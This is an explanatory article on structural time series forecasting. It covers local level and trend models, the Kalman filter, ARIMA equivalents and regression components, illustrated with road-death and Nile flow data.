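# Structural time series models: forecasting with level, trend and regression components and the Kalman filter

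## What a structural time series model is

A structural time series model is a statistical model for observations made over time. It treats each observation as the sum of parts that aren't observed separately: a level that drifts, a slope that gives the direction of the drift, the effects of other measured variables, and noise. An algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates these parts one observation at a time. At each step it also forecasts the next observation and gives a variance, which measures how far off the forecast is likely to be. Statisticians and economists use these models to forecast, to remove seasonal effects from data, and to judge whether a new law shifted a trend.

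A time series is any set of observations in order of time, such as the number of cars sold each year. Textbooks on structural models use the same few examples. One is the yearly volume of the Nile from 1871 to 1970, in units of 100 million cubic metres, which Koopman (2016) uses in the lecture slides *Local Level Model*. Two others are the yearly numbers of road deaths in Norway and in Finland from 1970 to 2003, with 34 values each. The fourth and longest is the monthly number of car drivers killed or seriously injured in Great Britain from January 1969 to December 1984, with 192 values. Seat belts became compulsory there on 31 January 1983, according to R Documentation's *Road Casualties in Great Britain 1969–84*, the help page for the data in the statistical language R. Analysts usually take natural logarithms of the three road series because equal steps in a logarithm are equal percentage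 changes, so a rise of 0.01 in the logarithm is a rise of about 1 per cent in the original number.

### From a fixed line to a moving one

The obvious way to forecast the Norwegian deaths is to regress them on time, as Antoniou, Bergel and colleagues (2005), in *Multilevel modelling and time series analysis in traffic safety research*, do with the logged series. The regression is

y_t = μ + νt + ε_t,

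where y_t is the observation in year t, μ is the intercept, ν is the slope and ε_t is whatever the line misses. One intercept and one slope must serve the whole history. The consequences for a forecast are odd. If a forecaster fits the line to n yearly values by least squares and extends it by one year, the forecast is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights that rise steadily from −2/n for the oldest to 4/n for the newest. With 34 Norwegian values, the 2003 figure enters the forecast for 2004 with weight 0.118 and the 1970 figure with weight −0.059. A bad year on the roads in 1970 therefore lowers the forecast for 2004, half as strongly as a bad 2003 raises it. That is sensible if the same straight line really has governed Norwegian road deaths since 1970, and hard to defend otherwise.

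Regression also assumes that the misses ε_t are white noise, meaning independent random values with mean zero and a constant variance. For example, the scores on successive throws of a die, minus 3.5, are white noise. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, about 2.9 for the die, and its square root is the standard deviation. If the misses also follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, about 95 per cent of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

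The assumption fails for the British drivers series. In *The local level model*, Commandeur and Koopman (2007) first fitted the simplest possible model to the logged series, a fixed level with no slope. The estimated level is the average of the data, 7.4061, and the variance around it is 0.0294, a standard deviation of 0.17. A normal distribution with those values would put 95 per cent of months between roughly 1,180 and 2,300 casualties. The residuals pass a test for normality, but they are not independent. The correlation between one month's residual and the next is 0.699, whereas independent residuals from 192 observations should stay within about ±0.144. A month above the average is a strong sign that the next will be above it too, and a forecast from the fixed level does not use this information.

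Such dependence makes a regression's standard errors unreliable as well as its forecasts. Antoniou and colleagues give an extreme case in which ten groups of 100 identical observations hold only ten observations' worth of information. The usual formula counts all thousand, so its standard errors are too small by a factor of ten. Successive months of a series also share information, as these grouped data do, but to a lesser degree.

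The structural model's remedy is to let the intercept vary over time, replacing the constant μ with a level μ_t that follows a random walk. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus new white noise. For example, if a gambler wins or loses a pound on each toss of a fair coin, the running total is a random walk, and nothing pulls it back to its starting point. A slope can also follow its own random walk. When Commandeur and Koopman let the level of the drivers series vary, the correlation between successive residuals fell from 0.699 to 0.009.

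That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The correlation between residuals twelve months apart was still 0.537, because casualties rise every winter and the model had no seasonal component. The residuals also failed the normality test, which they had passed before. The estimated level still followed the data closely, because a level that is free to move can absorb much of the seasonal variation. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a structural model is right, and its forecast errors are a better guide.

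The level and slope in a structural model can change over time, but they do not have to. If the disturbances that drive them have zero variance, the slope is constant, the level follows a straight line, and the model is the ordinary regression line. The analyst estimates these variances from the data, and so can in principle detect a series that follows a fixed line.

### Two equations and three kinds of estimate

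A structural model consists of an observation equation and a state equation. The observation equation relates the data to the hidden quantities. In the simplest case, the Nile's flow in a given year is that year's level plus noise, y_t = μ_t + ε_t. The state equation describes how the hidden quantities change from one period to the next. Here, next year's level is this year's level plus a disturbance, μ_{t+1} = μ_t + ξ_t. The state is the list of all the hidden quantities at time t. In this model it contains only the level. Adding a slope adds a second entry, and each regression coefficient adds one more.

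The noise term ε_t, called the irregular, affects only one observation, as when a clerk misreads a gauge, whereas the level disturbance ξ_t shifts the level permanently and so affects every later observation. A forecaster who sees an unusually low flow must estimate how much of the forecast error came from each, and a single observation isn't enough to tell. The standard model assumes that the two are normally distributed and independent of each other, so the forecaster can calculate the best split once their variances are known.

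How well an analyst can estimate the state at a given time depends on which observations are to hand. Commandeur, Koopman and Ooms (2011), in *Statistical Software for State Space Methods*, distinguish three cases, and the level of the Nile in 1900 can illustrate them:

- The predicted estimate uses the flows from 1871 to 1899.
- The filtered estimate adds the flow of 1900 itself.
- The smoothed estimate uses the whole series, 1871 to 1970.

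The Kalman filter produces the first two in a single forward pass through the data, and a second pass, backward from the end, produces the third, the smoothed estimates. Smoothed estimates are the right ones for describing history, but they don't show how well the model forecasts, because the smoothed level for 1900 uses seventy years of flows that a forecaster in 1899 did not have. In the final year of the data, the filtered and smoothed estimates are the same.

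### What "structural" means

"Structural" refers to how an analyst builds the model. As Commandeur and colleagues describe it, the analyst identifies each component separately, decides which ones the series needs, then puts them together. Durbin (2004), in *Introduction to state space time series analysis*, does this for the British drivers. A plot of the series shows a trend that rises, falls and then flattens, a seasonal effect that is high in winter and low in summer, and a sudden drop in early 1983. The price of petrol, the weather, the density of traffic and a cycle longer than a year might also matter, though none of these is visible in the plot. Each candidate becomes a term in a sum, with a meaning that someone who knows about roads could question. Durbin and Andrew Harvey kept all of these parts except the cycle in the model they used to study the seat belt law.

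A seasonal component is added to the model in the same way as a level. In one simple version for quarterly data, the effects of any four successive quarters add up to a small random disturbance around zero. The next quarter's effect is then minus the sum of the last three, plus the disturbance, so the state needs three extra entries to hold those three effects. The seasonal pattern repeats exactly if the disturbance variance is zero and can change over the years if it is positive. Subtracting the estimated seasonal effect from the data gives a seasonally adjusted series.

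Analysts choose the components of the model but observe only their sum. Two analysts who choose different components can therefore divide the same series differently, because the division depends partly on their assumptions as well as on the observations.

The main alternative is the ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) approach of George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. The analyst takes differences, y_t − y_{t−1}, until the series has no trend, and then models the correlations that remain. Durbin calls this a "black box" approach. He objects that the trend and seasonal pattern removed by differencing are often what the analyst wants to study, that several quite different ARIMA models may fit the same data equally well, and that regression effects, missing observations and changing coefficients are awkward to handle. He judges the comparison strongly in favour of the state space approach,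 though he was not a neutral judge, having co-written a leading textbook on it. The two approaches are closer than his objections suggest. Koopman shows that differencing a series with a random-walk level and noise leaves a first-order moving average, so the simplest structural model is also an ARIMA model. It is more restricted, because the correlation between its successive differences must lie between −½ and 0, whereas the ARIMA form also allows positive values. Commandeur and colleagues point out that software can also run the Kalman filter on ARIMA models, which takes care of missing observations. The structural model still differs in having named components, each of which the analyst can estimate directly.

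### Names and history

Structural time series models go by several names. Commandeur and Koopman's *An Introduction to State Space Time Series Analysis* calls them both "unobserved components" and "structural" models. Durbin notes that some writers prefer "dynamic linear models". "State space model" is a broader term for any model with an observation equation and a state equation, including ARIMA models.

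The idea comes from both economics and engineering, and the key papers in each field date from 1960. Forecasters were already using exponentially weighted averages, in which each observation gets a fixed fraction less weight than the one after it, and Milton Friedman had built a theory of expectations on them. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* recounts how John Muth looked for the kind of series that such an average forecasts best. He found that it was a random walk with added noise, which has two kinds of random component, one lasting a single period and the other lasting through all later periods. He also showed that the best forecast of the next period of such a series is the best forecast of every later period, since each is an estimate of the permanent component.

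In the same year, Kalman (1960) published the recursive method now called the Kalman filter in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. It was first used in navigation. *State Space Models*, a draft textbook chapter from 2020, reports that Kalman presented the paper that autumn at NASA's Ames Research Center, where the audience had great difficulty with his notation and concepts. By early 1961, engineers there had shown that the method could combine on-board optical measurements with the equations of motion well enough to guide a spacecraft, and the Apollo programme adopted it.

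Statisticians took up state space methods in the 1960s and 1970s, when they wanted forecasting models whose coefficients could change over time. Jeff Harrison and Colin Stevens published an influential paper in 1976, which Commandeur and colleagues cite as an early application of time-varying regression effects. Harvey's 1989 book, *Forecasting, Structural Time Series Models and the Kalman Filter*, brought the theory together and tied it to econometrics, where analysts were used to models whose parts have a direct interpretation. Its examples range from trends and cycles in the American economy to the British seat belt law, and it did much to spread state space methods beyond control engineering.

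### The order of the work

A forecaster who builds a structural model goes through roughly these steps, with some doubling back, since estimating the variances means running the filter many times:

1. Choose the trend: a level alone, or a level with a slope.
2. Add regressors, and decide whether their coefficients may change.
3. Run the Kalman filter through the data.
4. Divide each forecast and its error among the components.
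5. Estimate the variances and settle how the filter starts.
6. Build the interval for the next observation.
7. Check past intervals against what happened, and repair the model where they failed.

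## Choosing the trend: local level or local linear trend

A forecaster first has to decide whether the trend needs a slope. The local level model has no slope. Its level changes randomly from period to period, so the best forecast of next year's level is this year's level. The local linear trend model adds a slope, which is the expected change in the level each period, and the slope can also change randomly. The two models often give similar forecasts of the next observation, but twenty periods ahead, one model's forecast interval can be several times as wide as the other's.

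### The two models

The local level model consists of y_t = μ_t + ε_t and μ_{t+1} = μ_t + ξ_t. The local linear trend model keeps the first equation, adds the slope to the second and gives the slope a random walk of its own:

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + ν_t + ξ_t,

ν_{t+1} = ν_t + ζ_t.

The slope disturbance ζ_t is normal and independent, like the other two. The variances of ε_t, ξ_t and ζ_t are σ²_ε, σ²_ξ and σ²_ζ.

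Each disturbance changes a plot of the series in a different way. In logged road deaths, an irregular of 0.1 raises a single year by about 10 per cent, and a level disturbance of 0.1 raises every later year by as much. A slope disturbance bends the series, so its effect grows each year. If ζ_t is 0.02, the series is unchanged at t+1, 0.02 higher at t+2 and 0.04 higher at t+3. By t+11 it is 0.20 higher, and deaths are 22 per cent higher than they would have been. Slopes are hard to estimate because the bend is almost invisible when it happens, and long forecasts depend heavily on them because its effect is large ten years later.

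How a local level series looks depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, q = σ²_ξ/σ²_ε. Koopman plots simulated series with q equal to 10, 1 and 0.1. At q = 10, level disturbances account for 83 per cent of the variance of the change from one observation to the next, and the plot looks like a random walk. At q = 0.1, they account for 5 per cent, and the plot is a jagged band around a slowly moving level.

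### Setting variances to zero

Several familiar models are special cases, which an analyst reaches by fixing one or two variances at zero.

| Starting model | Variances fixed at zero | What remains | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local level | σ²_ξ | constant mean plus noise | average of all past observations |
| Local level | σ²_ε | pure random walk | last observation |
| Local linear trend | σ²_ζ | random walk with fixed drift, plus noise | line from the current level, with the fixed slope |
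| Local linear trend | σ²_ξ and σ²_ζ | straight line plus noise | the regression line, extended |
| Local linear trend | σ²_ξ | smooth trend plus noise | line from the current level, with the current slope |

Scott, in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, describes the local level model as a compromise between the models in the first two rows. A constant mean gives every past observation equal weight, and a random walk gives all the weight to the newest. When both variances are positive, the best weights are the exponentially declining ones that Muth justified, and the ratio of the variances determines how fast they decline.

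In the smooth trend model, the level never jumps, and it changes direction only as the slope drifts. Proietti notes in *Forecasting and Signal Extraction with Misspecified Models* that this model generates the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool economists use to separate trends from business cycles. The filter's smoothing parameter is the ratio σ²_ε/σ²_ζ. Although the plotted trend is smooth, the model's forecasts can swing a long way when a few new observations arrive, because the slope still follows a random walk.

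### How forecasts widen with the horizon

Suppose the forecaster knows the level at time t exactly. Under the local level model, the level h periods later is μ_t plus the h disturbances ξ_t to ξ_{t+h−1}. Each has mean zero, so the forecast is μ_t at every horizon, which is a flat line on the plot. The forecast error is the sum of those h disturbances and the final irregular, and its variance is

hσ²_ξ + σ²_ε.

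Under the local linear trend model, with the slope also known, the level gains ν_t in each period. The forecast is μ_t + hν_t, a straight line. The slope disturbances add extra variance, and they add it unevenly, because early ones have longer to accumulate. By time t+h, the level has gained ζ_t a total of h−1 times, ζ_{t+1} a total of h−2 times, and so on down to one. The squares of the numbers from 1 to h−1 add up to (h−1)h(2h−1)/6, so the forecast variance is

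hσ²_ξ + σ²_ε + σ²_ζ(h−1)h(2h−1)/6.

A numerical example uses σ²_ε = 0.003 and σ²_ξ = 0.005, which are close to the estimates for Norwegian road deaths, and a slope variance of 0.0005, a tenth of the level variance.

| Horizon h | Local level: variance | Standard deviation | Local linear trend: variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.17 | 0.043 | 0.21 |
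| 20 | 0.103 | 0.32 | 1.338 | 1.16 |

One step ahead, the two models have equal forecast variances because no slope disturbance has reached the level yet. At five steps the difference is moderate. At twenty, slope disturbances account for 92 per cent of the variance in the local linear trend model. For a country with 300 road deaths a year and a current slope of zero, the 95 per cent interval twenty years ahead runs from about 160 to 560 under the local level model and from about 31 to 2,900 under the local linear trend model. The second interval is too wide to be useful for planning road safety. At long horizons, the forecast standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon h in the local level model and with h to the power 1.5 in the local linear trend model.

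Real forecasts are less certain than this, because the forecaster has to estimate the current level and slope. An error in the estimated slope is multiplied by h in a forecast h steps ahead. Even with no slope in the model, uncertainty about the current level raises the one-step forecast variance from 0.0080 to 0.0102 for the Norwegian estimates.

### First differences and the ARIMA equivalents

An analyst can check whether the local level model is plausible before estimating anything, by looking at the changes from one observation to the next. Under the model, the change is

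y_t − y_{t−1} = ξ_{t−1} + ε_t − ε_{t−1}.

Its variance is σ²_ξ + 2σ²_ε. Two successive changes have one irregular in common, with opposite signs, because a freak high value produces a rise and then a fall. Their covariance is therefore −σ²_ε. Changes further apart have nothing in common, so their covariance is zero. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between successive changes:

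ρ_1 = −σ²_ε/(σ²_ξ + 2σ²_ε) = −1/(q + 2).

The Norwegian estimates give q = 1.44, which implies a correlation of −0.29 between successive changes. The correlation is −0.38 for the 33 changes in the logarithms of the yearly figures in Josheski's *Estimations procedures with RATS 8.0 or higher for Commandeur and Koopman's book*. With so few changes, the standard error is about 0.17, so the data agree well enough with the model.

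This pattern, one non-zero correlation and then nothing, is that of an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. The three numbers mean no autoregressive terms, one round of differencing and one moving-average term:

y_t − y_{t−1} = u_t + θu_{t−1},

where u_t is white noise. Its correlation between successive changes is θ/(1 + θ²). Koopman equates this with −1/(q + 2) and solves for the moving-average coefficient:

θ = ½(√(q² + 4q) − 2 − q).

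As q rises from 0 to infinity, θ rises from −1 towards 0. For Norway, θ is −0.32, so the newest observation has a weight of 1 + θ = 0.68 in the equivalent exponential smoothing.

For the local linear trend model the analyst has to take differences twice, which gives

ζ_{t−2} + ξ_{t−1} − ξ_{t−2} + ε_t − 2ε_{t−1} + ε_{t−2}.

Second differences more than two periods apart have no disturbance in common, so the model is an ARIMA(0,2,2). The correlation between successive second differences must lie between −2/3 and 0, and the correlation between those two periods apart must lie between 0 and 1/6. An unrestricted ARIMA(0,2,2) can have correlations outside both ranges.

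The limits on the local level model rule out momentum, in which a rise makes another rise more likely. If an analyst fits the model to a series with momentum, the estimates go to the edge of their allowed range. Proietti works through a case in which each change is a positive fraction of the previous change plus noise. The best-fitting θ is zero, so the irregular has no variance and the model reduces to a random walk, although the true series is more predictable than a random walk. Adding a slope is one way to represent momentum. The changes themselves then drift, so the series can have runs of rises and runs of falls.

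The restrictions tighten as components are added. In *Structural Time-Series Models*, Pollock counts four variances in a structural model with a trend and a seasonal component, compared with s + 1 coefficients and a variance in the equivalent moving average, where s is the number of seasons. For monthly data, the moving average therefore has 14 parameters. A model with fewer parameters is easier to estimate from a short series, and having fewer is a drawback only if four variances can't produce the true pattern.

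### Norway: a slope or none

Commandeur and Koopman choose between models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises parameters. In their version,

AIC = (1/n)[−2n log L + 2(d + w)],

where n is the number of observations, and log L is the log-likelihood per observation, a measure of how probable the model makes the data. The number of unknown starting values in the state is d, and the number of variances to estimate is w. Lower is better.

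For the log of Norwegian deaths from 1970 to 2003, Commandeur and Koopman estimated σ²_ε = 0.00327 and σ²_ξ = 0.00470 under the local level model. The AIC was −1.517, compared with 0.040 for a fixed level, so a moving level is clearly better. Adding a slope raised the AIC to −1.280, so they left the slope out.

The case against the slope is weaker than that difference suggests, because the two log-likelihoods have different numbers of terms. The analyst needs one observation to locate an unknown level and two to locate a level and a slope, which leaves 33 terms for the local level model and 32 for the model with a slope. Changing the units of the data shifts every term by the same constant, so it shifts the two totals by different amounts. If the analyst multiplies the logged deaths by 100, to read changes as percentages, the model with a slope has the lower AIC, by 0.03. AIC comparisons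 are safe between models with the same number of starting values, but choosing between a model with a slope and one without requires other evidence.

The other evidence for Norway is mixed. Road deaths fell from 560 in 1970 to 280 in 2003, an average of about 2.1 per cent a year, but a level that varies as much as Norway's could drift that far by chance. With a level variance of 0.0047 and 33 yearly changes, the standard error of the average change is about 1.2 per cent, so the average fall is less than two standard errors from zero.

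Commandeur, Bijleveld and colleagues (2011), in *On statistical interference in time series analysis*, added six years of data, extending the series to 2009, and this changed the choice of trend to a moving level with a fixed slope. The estimated slope was −0.023 a year with a standard error of 0.0096, a ratio of −2.43. An ordinary regression on time gave nearly the same slope but a ratio of −15.95, because it treats the forty years as independent and so understates the standard error by a factor of about seven. The choice of trend matters for planning because the forecast with the slope is 21 per cent below the flat one ten years ahead.

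### Finland: two answers from one model

Finnish road deaths fell steeply in the 1970s, rose in the late 1980s and then fell again, which makes a changing slope plausible. Commandeur and Koopman (2007), in *The local linear trend model*, fitted the full model to the logged series for 1970 to 2003 and obtained σ²_ε = 0.0032, σ²_ζ = 0.0015 and a level variance of practically zero, with an AIC of −1.279. Fixing the level variance at zero gave the smooth trend model, which had the same log-likelihood with one variance fewer, so the AIC fell to −1.338. They kept this version, and its residuals passed all their tests. The estimated slope was positive in 1970, 1982, 1984 to 1988 and 1998, and negative in all the other years.

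Josheski repeated the analysis in the econometrics program RATS without forcing the variances to be positive. The estimated level variance was −0.0042, which is impossible for a variance, so he set it to zero and recovered the published estimates.

The documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, includes a worked example with the same model and series, but its estimates are nearly the reverse. The level variance is 0.0074, the irregular variance is 0.0010 and the slope variance is practically zero. By these estimates, Finland has a varying level and a constant slope. The log-likelihood is 27.51, compared with 26.74 for the smooth trend. Because the model and data are the same, the search that led to the smooth trend must have stopped at a lower local maximum. With the slope fixed, Commandeur and Koopman's formula gives an AIC of −1.383, better than the −1.338 of the model they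 kept. Both models have two starting values, so the units do not affect this comparison.

The fixed slope has only a slight advantage, because the data are about twice as probable under it as under the smooth trend, and both models pass the residual tests. Their forecasts differ much more at long horizons. With the current state known, the standard deviation five years ahead is 0.22 for the smooth trend and 0.19 for the fixed slope, but twenty years ahead it is 1.95 and 0.39. The upper end of a 95 per cent interval at twenty years is then 45 times the central forecast under the smooth trend and about twice it under the fixed slope. Thirty-four yearly observations are barely enough to distinguish the two models, so anyone who needs a long forecast has to choose on other grounds.

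### A slope that returns to a long-run value

The explosive intervals come from letting the slope follow a random walk, which allows a country's road deaths to go on falling by 10 per cent a year, then by 20, with nothing to pull the rate back. A damped slope removes this possibility. In Scott's "semilocal" version the slope equation becomes

ν_{t+1} = D + φ(ν_t − D) + ζ_t,

where D is the long-run slope and φ, between −1 and 1 and usually positive, governs how slowly the slope returns to it. The level equation stays as it was. Suppose the long-run slope is −0.02 a year, the current slope is −0.08 and φ is 0.8. The expected slope is then about −0.04 after five years and −0.026 after ten. The forecast starts out steep and bends towards a line that falls by 2 per cent a year.

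SAS's *The SSM Procedure*, the manual for a commercial state space program, gives the special case D = 0, in which the forecast eventually levels off. Unlike a random-walk slope, a damped slope has a finite long-run variance, σ²_ζ/(1 − φ²), which SAS uses as the variance of the slope at the start of the series.

Damping has little effect on short forecasts and a large effect on long ones. In the numerical case above, with φ = 0.8 and everything else unchanged, the standard deviation falls from 0.21 to 0.19 at five steps ahead and from 1.16 to 0.51 at twenty. With damping, the variance eventually grows in proportion to h, as it does in the local level model, but at a faster rate.

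Scott recommends the local linear trend when the analyst thinks the series is moving in a particular direction and wants forecasts to continue a recent rise or fall, but he warns that the extra flexibility brings extra volatility. For long horizons he prefers the semilocal version. He illustrates this by forecasting the next 360 days of the S&P 500 share index from five years of daily closing values. The two models gave similar central forecasts, but the local linear trend's intervals were so wide that they included a small chance of the index closing near zero, while the semilocal intervals were close to the uncertainty seen over the five years. Scott judges the intervals by whether they look plausible and does not compare them with the index's later values. The example therefore shows that the local linear trend's random-walk slope is too loose for this purpose, but not whether the semilocal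 intervals are the right width.

Damping requires the analyst to estimate D and φ as well as the variances, and a short series contains little information about D or φ. The model also holds D constant. If the long-run rate of change has shifted, the forecast will return to an outdated slope, and its interval will be too narrow to reflect the resulting error.

### A rule of choice

For forecasts one or two periods ahead, the local level model is a sensible start. A fixed slope is worth adding if the series has moved in one direction for most of its history, the estimated slope is at least twice its standard error, and there is reason to think the cause will continue. The slope should vary only if the direction has plainly changed within the data, and a varying slope should be damped when forecasting more than about five periods ahead. Knowledge of the subject matters more as the horizon grows,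 because the data contain less information about slopes than about levels.

If a series has a slope, forecasts from a local level model lag behind it, and the average error settles at the slope divided by 1 + θ. For Norway, with a slope of −0.023, the forecasts would be about 3 per cent too high on average, while the standard deviation of the errors is about 10 per cent. A forecaster would need about 35 years of errors to be confident that the lag was real, so a long run of errors with the same sign deserves attention before it becomes statistically significant.

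An irregular variance near zero is another warning, because few real series are free of noise. Proietti fitted a wandering level with a fixed slope to the logarithm of Italian GDP and estimated an irregular variance of practically zero. The trend had absorbed all the variation, and the residuals still rose and fell in a pattern that suggested a missing business cycle. The British drivers series has a milder form of this problem, with local level estimates that give a high q of 5.3 because the level is absorbing seasonal variation.

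A slope variance near zero is less worrying, and usually means the slope can be constant or left out. For the British drivers data, Commandeur and Koopman estimated a slope variance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and a slope of about 0.0003 a month, and they dropped the slope.

When one variance estimate is zero and another is clearly positive, as in the Finnish case, the analyst should rerun the estimation from several starting values and compare the log-likelihoods before deciding whether the level or the slope varies over time.

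## Adding regressors with fixed or changing coefficients

The trend models forecast a series from its own past alone. A forecaster who also knows the price of petrol, or the date of a new law, can add it to the observation equation as a regressor:

y_t = μ_t + β_t x_t + ε_t,

where x_t is the regressor's value at time t and β_t is its coefficient, the change in y_t that goes with a rise of one unit in x_t. The level μ_t is now the underlying value of the series when the regressor is zero.

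Software manuals often describe regressors as "time-invariant" or "time-varying", usually referring to the coefficient. For example, the price of petrol changes every month, but the effect of a 1 per cent rise on road casualties may be the same in 1970 and 1984. A regressor whose value never changes is of no use in a model for a single series. Suppose a forecaster adds a country's land area, which has the same value c every year. The series then contains μ_t + βc. Raising β by one and lowering every level by c leaves this sum unchanged, so no amount of data can separate the effect of land area from the level.

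### Three equations for a coefficient

Each coefficient is one entry in the state, and its state equation determines whether it can change. The simplest equation is β_{t+1} = β_t, which keeps the coefficient fixed. Antoniou and colleagues used it for the British drivers series, with the logged petrol price as a regressor. Their model also had a random-walk level, a fixed seasonal pattern and a variable for the seat belt law. The estimated coefficient was −0.277 with a standard error of 0.098. Both series are in logarithms, so a 1 per cent rise in the price was associated with a fall of about 0.28 per cent in casualties, presumably because people drove less. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.47 to −0.08, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

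When a regression coefficient is fixed, its filtered estimate still changes over time because the Kalman filter revises it with every observation. The early revisions are large, so a plot of the filtered estimates normally wanders for the first few years and then settles.

Adding a disturbance lets the coefficient itself drift:

β_{t+1} = β_t + η_t,

where η_t is normal white noise with variance σ²_η. Koopman (2020), in *The Econometrics of Time-Varying Parameters*, writes this for several coefficients at once and allows their disturbances to be correlated. Ten coefficients then need 55 variances and covariances, far more than most series can support. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, give each coefficient an independent random walk, which needs only ten variances.

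A random-walk coefficient can end up anywhere. If the analyst expects it to stay near some normal value b, a mean-reverting equation is more suitable:

β_{t+1} = b + φ(β_t − b) + η_t.

The equation for a coefficient that reverts to a mean b has the same form as the equation for a damped slope, with φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the coefficient follows a random walk, and it is fixed if it starts at b and the disturbance η_t has zero variance. In a monthly series with φ = 0.95, b = 1 and a current coefficient of 1.4, the expected coefficient is 1.22 after a year, and half of any departure from b is expected to disappear in about 13 months. If η_t has a standard deviation of 0.05, the coefficient's long-run standard deviation is 0.16, whereas the standard deviation of a random walk with the same disturbances reaches 0.55 after ten years. Each such regressor needs two entries in the state, one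 for b and one for the current departure from b, and the observation equation multiplies both by x_t.

### When to let a coefficient drift

Investors often let a coefficient drift when they estimate a share's beta, its sensitivity to the stock market. A beta of 1.2 means the share tends to rise by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent. Betas change as companies borrow, repay debt or enter new businesses, so a fixed coefficient looks wrong. But a changing beta is difficult to estimate because monthly returns contain little information about it.

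In an invented example, the market moves by 4.5 per cent every month, up or down, and the share's own noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The share's beta follows a random walk with a standard deviation of 0.05 a month, or 0.17 over a year. Dividing the share's return by the market's return gives a one-month estimate of beta whose error has a standard deviation of 1.11, more than twenty times the monthly drift. The Kalman filter therefore gives each new monthly estimate a weight of 4.4 per cent. Even with the right variances and a long history, the filter's beta has a standard error of 0.24, so an estimate of 1.2 is compatible with a true beta anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.7.

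The table compares the two choices in this case after ten years of data.

| True beta | Model | Actual standard deviation of the error in beta | Standard error from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | fixed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Constant | drifting | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Drifting | fixed | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Drifting | drifting | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Letting a coefficient drift when it is actually constant raises the variance of the forecast error by only about 1.4 per cent in an ordinary month, because the share's own noise is much larger than the effect of an error in beta. The added variance grows with the square of the regressor. If the market falls by 20 per cent, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 6.0 points with the drifting coefficient and 5.4 with the fixed one. Fixing a coefficient that actually drifts is the worse mistake here, since the estimate's true error is more than three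 times its standard error.

The data can show drift in a coefficient only if the regressor keeps varying throughout the sample. If the petrol price stays flat for ten years, those years hold no information about its effect, and the model can only interpolate the coefficient. The drift must also be large enough to distinguish from noise and last long enough to distinguish from a run of odd observations. A single outlier in a month when x_t is extreme can look like a change in the coefficient, and so can an omitted regressor whose relation to x_t has shifted.

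To test whether a coefficient drifts, an analyst fits the model twice, with the variance σ²_η fixed at zero and with it free, and compares the log-likelihoods. These are comparable because both versions have the same number of starting values. Twice the difference needs to exceed only about 2.7 for significance at the 5 per cent level, compared with 3.84 for an ordinary parameter. The threshold is lower because a variance can't be negative, so when the coefficient is constant, the estimate is exactly zero in at least half of all samples and large differences are rarer. A cruder check is to estimate a fixed coefficient separately on each half of the series and compare the difference between the two estimates with its standard error.

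The test is often unclear, and the choice then requires judgement. Brodersen and colleagues prefer fixed coefficients when the relation has been stable in the past. They expect stability when the regressor is similar in nature to the series, such as sales of the same product in another region. The moving level then captures local variation. They use drifting coefficients when they believe the relation itself changes.

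Some coefficients can be fixed while others change. In a model for the British drivers, for example, the petrol coefficient could drift while the coefficient of the seat belt law stayed fixed. The analyst fixes a coefficient by setting the variance of its changes to zero. Starting with every coefficient fixed and freeing the one with the best reason to change keeps the number of variances small and makes the result easier to explain.

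### Regressors that resemble the level or the slope

A moving level can follow almost any slow movement in a series, including movements that a regressor caused. With the level of the drivers series fixed, Antoniou and colleagues estimated the petrol coefficient at −0.45, eight standard errors from zero. When they let the level move, the estimate shrank to −0.28, 2.8 standard errors from zero. In the fixed-level model, the petrol price was the only variable that could follow the slow changes in casualties, so the model attributed all of them to it. The residuals of that model were also strongly correlated, which made the coefficient's standard error too small.

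Adding regressors also reduced the estimated variance of the level disturbance, from 0.00095 with no regressors to 0.00047 with the seat belt law and 0.00027 with both the law and the petrol price. A useful regressor accounts for variation that the level would otherwise absorb, which narrows the forecast intervals as long as the forecaster knows the regressor's future values.

A regressor that grows steadily has the same effect in the model as a fixed slope. If x_t rises by c each period, β x_t rises by βc, and an analyst can estimate only the sum of βc and the fixed slope ν. If the analyst replaced the Norwegian slope of −0.023 a year with any variable that grew by the same amount every year, its coefficient would be exactly as many standard errors from zero as the slope was.

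The two versions fit equally well but can give very different forecasts. Suppose the regressor is the logarithm of traffic, which has grown by exactly 0.03 a year. One model has a slope of −0.023 and no traffic effect, and the other has no slope and a traffic coefficient of −0.77. If traffic stops growing, the forecast ten years ahead is 21 per cent below the current level in the first model and unchanged in the second. Real regressors grow less evenly, and we can distinguish the two explanations only by using the regressor's departures from a steady trend. A slope that varies over time can also reproduce the effects of many of those departures. An analyst who includes both a trending regressor and a slope should therefore expect a large standard error for the coefficient, and needs a reason from outside the data to drop either of them.

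The effect of a regressor that barely changes is hard to distinguish from the level, so its coefficient has a large standard error. Errors in the estimated coefficient and level offset each other, so the sum of the level and the regressor's effect can be accurate even when the separate estimates are not.

A related problem arises when a regressor varies around a value far from zero. When Antoniou and colleagues added the petrol price, the estimated level at the start of the series dropped from 7.41 to 6.78, although the casualty figures were the same. The logged price was about −2.3 at that time, and the new level was the value expected at a logged price of zero, or roughly ten times the actual price. This affects only the meaning of the level if the coefficient is fixed, but it affects the model itself if the coefficient drifts. A coefficient that drifts by 0.01 a month, multiplied by −2.3,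 moves the series by 0.023, which is more than the level's own monthly standard deviation of 0.016. The estimated drift in the coefficient could therefore be movement in the level. Subtracting the regressor's average before fitting the model removes most of the problem.

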